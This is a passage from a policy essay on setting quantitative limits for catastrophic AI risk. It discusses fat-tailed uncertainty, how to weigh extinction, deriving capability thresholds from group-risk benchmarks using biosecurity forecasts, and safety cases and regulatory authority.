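The most ambitious argument from uncertainty comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. The argument depends on the difference between thin-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls at least exponentially as severity increases, and fat-tailed ones, in which it falls more slowly.

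Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century. Both give roughly a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but they differ greatly at higher temperatures.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Past data can't easily show which distribution is right, because extreme outcomes have rarely or never happened.

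Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit of future consumption. It has three main assumptions.

1. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely future consumption could vary.
3. People learn about that spread from a finite number of observations, and their initial beliefs give some weight to very large values.

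Under these assumptions, the amount is infinite. The second and third assumptions produce a fat tail, and the first makes that tail dominate the calculation. If consumption halves repeatedly, each halving quadruples the value of an extra unit of consumption, under a common assumption about risk aversion. But with a fat tail, each further halving eventually becomes only slightly less likely than the one before. For example, if the probability falls as the tenth power of the number of halvings, 101 halvings are only about 10 percent less likely than 100. The value keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, so the total has no limit.

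In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects to the first assumption because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't guarantee the theorem's result, which depends on how fat the tail is and how fast the value of consumption rises as consumption falls. The theorem also doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their danger would be no reason to choose one policy over another.

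Pindyck agrees that the value of an extra unit must have a maximum, perhaps some large multiple of the value of a statistical life. In his simple model, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one. If the value stops rising at 10°C of warming, where consumption has fallen by 91 percent, the fat tail makes almost no difference, and both expected values are about 13.

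But that result depends on the maximum. When Pindyck uses one about four times as high, which applies from 15°C, the expected value is still about 13 for the thin tail but rises to about 23 for the fat one. Weitzman had already accepted that a maximum removes the infinity, but said the answer then depends on a number nobody knows how to choose.

Millner finds this last defence too strong. With some reasonable utility functions, the answer is moderate and not very sensitive to the exact settings. He also cites Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if a utility function has both an upper and a lower limit and ranks one policy above another, sufficiently unlikely events can't reverse that ranking. However, Millner shows that total welfare can have no lower limit even if each person's utility has one, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the sum.

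Later evidence is mixed. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, examined estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide in three leading climate-economics models. The tails were fat enough for the theorem to apply in one model, when it gave future harm nearly as much weight as present harm, but not in the other two. Published estimates from the wider literature were also consistent with the theorem. The infinite result is hard to defend, since it requires giving something infinite value, but Weitzman was right that extreme outcomes can decide a policy even when nobody can estimate them well.

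### When the stakes are a number of lives

A limit on deaths avoids the infinity, because a disaster can't kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive. But the largest disasters can still account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose the yearly frequency of AI disasters that kill at least N people is inversely proportional to N, from one death up to 8 billion. Disasters that kill more than 80 million people then account for about 24 percent of expected deaths. If the frequency is instead inversely proportional to the square root of N, they account for 95 percent. Choosing between these two assumptions is largely guesswork, since nobody has observed an AI disaster of that size.

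A steep penalty makes this dependence worse. If the regulator squares the death toll, events above 80 million account for 99.5 percent of the score even on the first curve, so evidence about smaller disasters hardly affects the score. A neutral count is more robust because it gives substantial weight to accidents that people can study. Uncertainty about the tail is therefore a reason to avoid a high exponent, although people often cite it in support of one.

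### Human extinction

HSE's benchmark, extended to 8 billion deaths at the neutral slope of 1, allows a yearly probability of about 1 in 800 billion. At slope 2, it allows about 1 in 130 billion billion. These limits would follow from treating all of humanity like the neighbours of a chemical plant. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If such an impact would kill everyone, its probability is already 800 times the slope 1 limit.

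Showing that an AI system meets even the neutral limit would take extraordinary evidence. If each safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and extinction would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if all of them failed, a developer would need three fully independent arguments to meet the neutral limit and six to meet the limit with slope 2. In practice, either limit would ban any system that has a plausible way of causing extinction, so the choice of slope matters much less here than for smaller disasters.

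These limits count only people alive today. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone, a comparison that Schubert and colleagues later adapted for their survey. He thought the deaths of the last 1 percent would make a far greater difference than those of the other 99 percent, because they would also end human history, which might otherwise continue for another billion years.

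On this view, extinction carries far more weight even in a neutral count. Suppose 100 million people would be born each year for the next million years. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives and be about 12,500 times as bad as 8 billion deaths alone. The neutral limit would fall to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Each life still counts the same, so this isn't catastrophe aversion. On the graph, the criterion line would keep a slope of 1 up to the point where humanity could no longer recover, and then drop sharply.

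The million-year assumption is generous. If other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, the expected future is only 1,000 years, or 100 billion births. Future people would then outnumber the living by about 12 to 1, a large ratio but not an astronomical one.

Some philosophers reject the premise that preventing future lives is a loss of this kind. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. Someone who is never born can't be deprived of anything. This view fits the common belief that a couple who choose not to have children do nobody any wrong. But it has trouble with policies that change who will be born. If wasting resources today leads to a poorer world with different inhabitants, none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet the waste still seems wrong.

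Economists often avoid the question without saying so. Millner points out that Weitzman's framework implicitly uses average wellbeing to evaluate a population. If future people would be about as well off as people today, their absence leaves the average unchanged and counts as no loss. But under the same rule, creating someone with a life not worth living can count as an improvement if everyone else is even worse off. Adding up everyone's wellbeing avoids that result, but it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one.

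Millner prefers a compromise in which a new life adds value only if its wellbeing is above a critical level. If future people had a wellbeing of 10 and the critical level were 8, each would add 2 instead of 10, and the loss of the future would count for a fifth as much. If their wellbeing were below 8, their absence would count as a gain. The weight given to extinction therefore depends on a moral choice and a forecast of how good the future will be, and a safety agency has no special expertise in either.

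### Tiny chances of vast losses

If extinction would mean the loss of 100 trillion lives, a 1 in a trillion chance of it is as bad as 100 certain deaths. A risk-neutral regulator would therefore let 99 people die to remove that chance. Larger guesses about the number of future people would justify larger sacrifices, and eventually almost every decision would depend on far-fetched extinction scenarios. Many people regard this as a decisive objection to counting future people. A steep penalty on mass-casualty outcomes has the same problem to a greater degree, even if it counts only people alive today.

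| Way of counting | Separate deaths as bad as a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Neutral, people alive now | 0.008 |
| Neutral, with 100 trillion future people | 100 |
| Exponent of 2, people alive now | 64 million |

Setting a maximum on how bad an outcome can be counted as solves the problem in principle, as Chichilnisky's theorem shows, but the maximum has to be low enough to make a practical difference. The squared death toll already has a maximum, reached at 8 billion deaths, and it still produces the 64 million in the table. A much lower maximum would avoid this, but the regulator would then have to treat some enormous disasters as hardly worse than others.

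Ignoring every probability below some cutoff is simpler, but people can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below the cutoff, just as operators can split a plant to get around a per-site limit. If the cutoff is 1 in a trillion and 1,000 companies each impose half that risk, the regulator would ignore every company even though their total risk is 500 times the cutoff. A cutoff would therefore have to apply to the industry's combined risk.

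Ord and colleagues respond to a version of the objection in which nobody could safely drop a pencil, because nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for a model that can help design a virus, because there is a known way for the model to cause a disaster and no equally plausible way for withholding it to cause the same one.

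The objection is also much weaker when the probability isn't tiny. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. A regulator who believed that figure would have ample reason to act, even without counting future generations or penalizing mass-casualty outcomes disproportionately.

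## Deriving a capability threshold from a group-risk limit

Developers cannot test a model against a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, but they can test whether it helps beginners with laboratory work or finds flaws in well-protected software. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that a model had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time. To apply a limit on group risk, a regulator has to connect capability thresholds like this one to a number of deaths and a frequency.

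### From a limit to a capability

Koessler and colleagues describe three steps.

1. Set a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a capability to the harm in question.
3. Find the level of capability at which the modelled risk crosses the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

For one kind of misuse, the risk model can be as simple as

$$F_c(N)=A\cdot s(c)\cdot h(N)$$

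Here A is the number of serious attempts a year, s(c) is the chance that an attempt succeeds when AI has capability c, and h(N) is the chance that a successful attempt kills N or more people. If L(N) is the limit on added risk, the capability threshold is the lowest c at which

$$F_c(N)-F_0(N)>L(N)$$

for any N, where F₀ is the frequency without the AI's help. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, 1 in 100 successes would kill at least 100,000 people, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The AI may then raise the chance of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The slope of the criterion line affects this calculation only through L(N). If capable AI also tempts more people to try, A rises too and the model understates the risk.

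Koessler and colleagues want the result to inform the capability threshold but not decide it, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps on the path to harm.

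They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate, or if the capability is very beneficial. But a company could use the exception for benefits to excuse almost any release. It seems safer, as they also suggest, to have a company that exceeds the risk threshold notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

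### Risk models and proposed limits since 2025

Researchers have started to build the models needed for the second step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into scenarios and estimates, for each one, how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and how much harm results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. The estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, and the researchers also tried using language models to simulate experts.

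These methods only count the scenarios that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) addresses this problem by alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes and assigning losses and probabilities to them. This should reduce the number of overlooked scenarios, but nobody can know how many remain.

The model closest to a group-risk calculation comes from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research centre GovAI. In its scenario, AI substantially increases the number of science undergraduates who could make a dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. (GovAI's online summary gives 0.1 and 0.6 percent, and about 10,000 deaths.) Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.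 Eleven reviewers made similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

Most companies are still far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's risk-modelling method a score of 9 percent and called for explicit estimates of the probability and size of each harm. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a survey published in November 2026, the evidence on catastrophic risks still comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

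The computer scientist Stuart Russell is one of the few people who have proposed a number for the limit itself. According to The New World, he thinks developers should have to prove that the risk of losing control of an AI system is below a strict threshold. He compares this with the 1 in a million yearly risk that society accepts for a nuclear meltdown, and suggests that people might accept a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction from AI. He says some chief executives put the actual risk nearer 1 in 10.

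Russell's limit is lenient by the standards of chemical plants. If it is a yearly figure, it is 8,000 times higher than HSE's single-site benchmark extended to 8 billion deaths at slope 1. His two figures also imply a shallow line, with a slope of about 0.3 if a meltdown eventually killed 4,000 people. He probably didn't intend them as points on a line, but a regulator who copied both would adopt the opposite of a penalty on mass casualties.

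### The British limit applied to an epidemic

The following example derives a capability threshold from HSE's benchmark. It rests on six assumptions.

- **Harm.** The event is an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills at least 100,000.
- **Limit.** The benchmark of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year extends to 100,000 deaths, which is 2,000 times the death toll HSE had in mind.
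- **Scope.** The whole AI industry may add as much risk as Britain's 1,400 major chemical sites would if every site were exactly at its limit.
- **Baseline.** Only the risk that AI adds counts, compared with a world in which AI lacks the capability in question.
- **Estimates.** The difference between two median forecasts is a fair estimate of the added risk.
- **Test.** Risk rises in a straight line with the share of beginners who succeed at a set of laboratory tasks.

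The first three assumptions give these yearly limits.

| Scope | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 in 10 million | 5 in 100 billion |
| 1,400 sites | 1.4 in 10,000 | 7 in 100 million |

The forecasts come from two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 people, who answered a similar question. The later question covered any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

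| Scenario | Median forecast without it | Median forecast with it | Multiple of neutral limit | Multiple of slope-2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on a written test (2025) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 86 | 170,000 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a virus (2025) | 0.3% | 1.25% | 68 | 140,000 |
| Same, with safeguards (2025) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 7 | 14,000 |
| AI makes beginners five times as successful in a laboratory trial (later survey) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 29 | 57,000 |

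The multiples compare the added risk with the limits for 1,400 sites. Every scenario exceeds even the neutral limit, so the choice of slope doesn't change the result for any of them. The safeguards in the third row are compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and protections against misuse of the models. Experts expected these safeguards to remove about 90 percent of the added risk, but they would have to remove 98.5 percent to meet the neutral limit.

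The choice of slope matters when the added risk is between 7 in 100 million and 1.4 in 10,000 a year. Some forecasters' estimates fall in that range. A quarter of the people in the later survey put the *total* risk at 0.005 percent or less, so the part they attribute to AI must be within the neutral limit. For a total of 0.005 percent, that part would still exceed the slope-2 limit if AI accounted for more than about one part in 700. For these forecasters, the slope could decide whether the industry may go ahead.

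OpenAI's o3 model had already matched top virologists on the written test by April 2025, although most participants in the 2025 survey had expected this to happen after 2030. Their conditional forecasts put the risk at 1.5 percent once this happened, but the median forecast in the later survey was still 0.3 percent.

The later survey accompanied a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. After seeing this result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate to 0.2 percent. The trial is probably a better guide to danger than the written test, but the models it used are now more than a year old.

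The third step also relies on the trial. Parry and colleagues asked what the yearly risk would be if a repeat of the trial found higher success rates among beginners with AI. The median answer was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of them succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did and 1.3 percent if half did. Each additional percentage point of success therefore adds about 0.02 percentage points of yearly risk. The neutral limit allows AI to raise beginners' success rate by up to 0.7 percentage points. Slope 2 allows only 0.00035 points, or about one extra success among 290,000 beginners.

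Neither threshold is practical to test this way. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.7 points. They would need about 60 billion, more than seven times the world's population, for the slope-2 threshold. If the groups were of equal size, even the 2025 result is compatible with a true gain of about six points, which would add roughly nine times the risk that the neutral limit allows. A developer would have to use a cheaper test and set the threshold well below the level at which a trial would show a clear effect.

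The assumption about scope is the most doubtful, because an epidemic could threaten all 8 billion people in the world, not just the 69 million threatened by Britain's chemical sites. If every country accepted as much risk per inhabitant as Britain would with all its sites at the limit, the worldwide limits would be 116 times higher, at 1.6 percent a year for slope 1 and 8 in a million a year for slope 2. The choice of slope would then decide every case in the table, since every row would meet the neutral limit and exceed the steep one.

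This larger allowance is generous, because nearly all of Britain's sites are well below the benchmark. It also assumes that the epidemic kills only 100,000 people. A neutral limit set at that level allows about 1,600 expected deaths a year from epidemics of any one size, while GovAI's model predicts 12,000. The neutral limit probably still rules out a risk that large, but the margin is far smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

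### What the limit should cover

If each model or developer has its own limit, the total permitted risk grows as more are added, as it does with chemical plants, so only an industry-wide limit caps the public's exposure. If five developers split an industry-wide limit of 1.4 in 10,000 equally, each would get 2.8 in 100,000. Shares based on revenue would favour incumbents.

The limit also has to specify which harms count. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards, which is about the same as the old limits combined. If a single AI limit covers epidemics, cyberattacks and loss of control, a developer that uses the whole allowance on epidemics has none left for the other two.

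Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period may suit companies' planning, but warn that a weapon could take several years to develop. A yearly limit is also misleading for permanent releases. If published model weights add a 1 in 10,000 risk every year for 20 years, the decision to publish them creates a total risk of about 1 in 500.

The slope depends partly on whether the limit counts indirect harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit that covers direct effects, such as harm by malicious users, but not indirect ones, such as job losses. A regulator would have a good argument for a slightly steeper line if the limit excluded deaths from overwhelmed hospitals as indirect, but not if it counted them.

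Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the absolute increase in risk. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people. It is harder to decide what to compare a model with when rivals release similar ones.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and the release of any one would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Once one model is released, the other four add almost nothing. If each company assumes that the others will release, each can report a marginal risk near zero, although together they have added 0.4 points. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company will behave recklessly in this way, partly because it expects its competitors to.

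European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues compare this requirement to the use of marginal risk in AI. It works well for trains because existing trains are already safe, but in AI it would make the first reckless release the standard for everyone else. Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as a world without models above a stated capability, avoids this problem and lets companies share responsibility for the total risk.

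A fixed baseline doesn't remove competitive pressure. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them. OpenAI has proposed limits for all developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it hasn't said exactly where the first limit should be.

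AI might also prevent disasters. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes using AI to detect outbreaks early and screen orders for genetic material. OpenAI argues that frontier AI can help defenders strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive capabilities become widespread.

Suppose a natural pandemic that kills a million people has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, and AI cuts that chance by a tenth. AI would then prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the same AI added a 0.4 percent annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000, it would cause 400 expected deaths a year. The benefit is five times the harm if every death counts equally, and 50 times the harm if the regulator squares each event's death toll, because the disasters AI prevents are larger than the ones it causes. Defenders of a steep penalty rarely mention that it can also give more weight to AI's benefits.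 A criterion line based only on the disasters AI causes would leave out those benefits, whatever its slope.

The regulator should credit a release only with benefits that depend on it. A public health agency could run an outbreak detector on a restricted model, so the detector's benefits are a weak argument for giving everyone access, though a better one for developing the model.

Shipping regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, but some benefits aren't reflected in any market. A scientific discovery, for example, may be worth far more than the company that made it ever earns. Ziosi and colleagues note that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for such public goods and under high uncertainty. They mention an alternative from climate planning: testing each option against many possible futures instead of one best guess.

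### Four ways to write the limit

The regulator can write the limit as a steep line, a set of tiers, a neutral line with cautious estimates, or a ban above some level of harm. The table uses the limits for 1,400 sites.

| Design | Yearly limit for 100,000 deaths | Who has most reason to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep line, slope 2 | 7 in 100 million | People who think deaths are worse in themselves when they happen together |
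| Slightly steep line, slope 1.13 | 5 in 100,000 | People who think large disasters do extra damage that estimates leave out |
| Tiers by death toll | Depends on the tier | Anyone who thinks larger disasters must be rarer |
| Neutral line with cautious estimates | 1.4 in 10,000 | People who give every expected death the same weight |
| Ban above some harm | None at this size | People who think extinction is different in kind |

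The Ebola estimate of indirect deaths suggests a steeper slope of 1.13, which makes the limit less than three times as strict as the neutral one. The middle half of the forecasts in the later survey ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. A regulator persuaded by the instrumental argument would therefore gain more from better forecasts than from a more exact slope. A slope of 2 would make the limit much stricter, but the historical evidence doesn't support it. Risk-weighting that squares probabilities would roughly halve the neutral limit at every death toll.

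A regulator could set tiers, with separate limits for disasters that kill at least 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people. The tiers are neutral if each limit is 100 times lower than the one before, and they match slope 2 if each is 10,000 times lower. In an interview with NDTV, Russell advised governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which fits this design. Tiers are easy to explain and don't require a formula. But within a tier, the limit allows a disaster that kills 9 million to be as likely as one that kills 100,000, so the regulator needs enough tiers to keep each one narrow.

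**A neutral line with cautious estimates.** *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving a margin of safety for errors in estimating and reducing risk. For this, a regulator could use a high forecast instead of the median, such as one that only a quarter of forecasters exceed. People who expect indirect deaths can add them to the estimate. The main danger is that people add caution at every stage until nobody knows the total, so the regulator should publish the unadjusted estimate beside the adjusted one. This design looks the easiest to defend for disasters that kill thousands or millions, because each side can see which assumption is in dispute.

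A strict ban on any chance of extinction would be impossible to satisfy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite. The ALARP test would then be unworkable too, because no precaution could cost too much. A workable ban needs either a probability limit, such as Russell's 1 in 100 million, or a rule about evidence, such as forbidding any system for which reviewers find a credible path to extinction. A regulator could combine such a ban with a neutral line for less severe outcomes.

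The fairness argument for accepting shared risks gives no reason to prefer any of the four designs, since a worldwide disaster already exposes everyone. People who reject limits based on deaths would focus on detailed scenarios and new assessments after incidents.

### How a safety case could carry the limit

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, nuclear operators submit safety cases to the regulator and update them after significant changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

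To show that a model meets a group-risk limit, a safety case would open with a claim such as "this model adds less than 2.8 in 100,000 a year to the frequency of epidemics that kill 100,000 people". Supporting claims would cover the number of likely attackers, how much the model helps them, how often safeguards stop them and how well society would respond. A tiered limit would need one such claim per tier, with stronger evidence for the higher tiers. Under a ban, the developer would claim that no credible path to the forbidden harm exists, and reviewers would try to find one.

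A steeper slope requires a stronger safety argument. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in a safety case adds 1 in a million to the yearly risk of disaster, as in the example of the flawed report. That is well within the industry's neutral limit of 1.4 in 10,000, but it is 14 times the slope-2 limit. One good argument, which AI developers are still learning to write, could therefore support a neutral limit, while a slope-2 limit would require at least two independent ones.

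### Who should choose

Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. The American nuclear regulator, for example, expects operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI developers mostly set their own limits. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them.

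That seems right, because a developer that chooses its own limit decides how much danger other people should accept for its product. The slope is a judgement about values, so a legislature could choose it and the total permitted risk after public consultation, and leave a safety agency to check the estimates. Raman and colleagues would involve a wide range of groups in setting thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that include the public.

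If the regulator sets only the risk limit, each developer can work out its own capability threshold and look for cheaper safeguards, and the rules don't go out of date with every new model. The regulator then needs enough expertise to judge the developer's risk model, and perhaps to build its own, because the developer has a strong interest in a low risk estimate.

A national regulator is the natural authority for harms that would stay within one country, but if a disaster could kill millions across the world, all the countries exposed to it have a strong claim to help set the limit. Most of the leading developers are American, while about 96 percent of the people exposed to a worldwide epidemic live outside the United States. No international body yet has the power to set such a limit.
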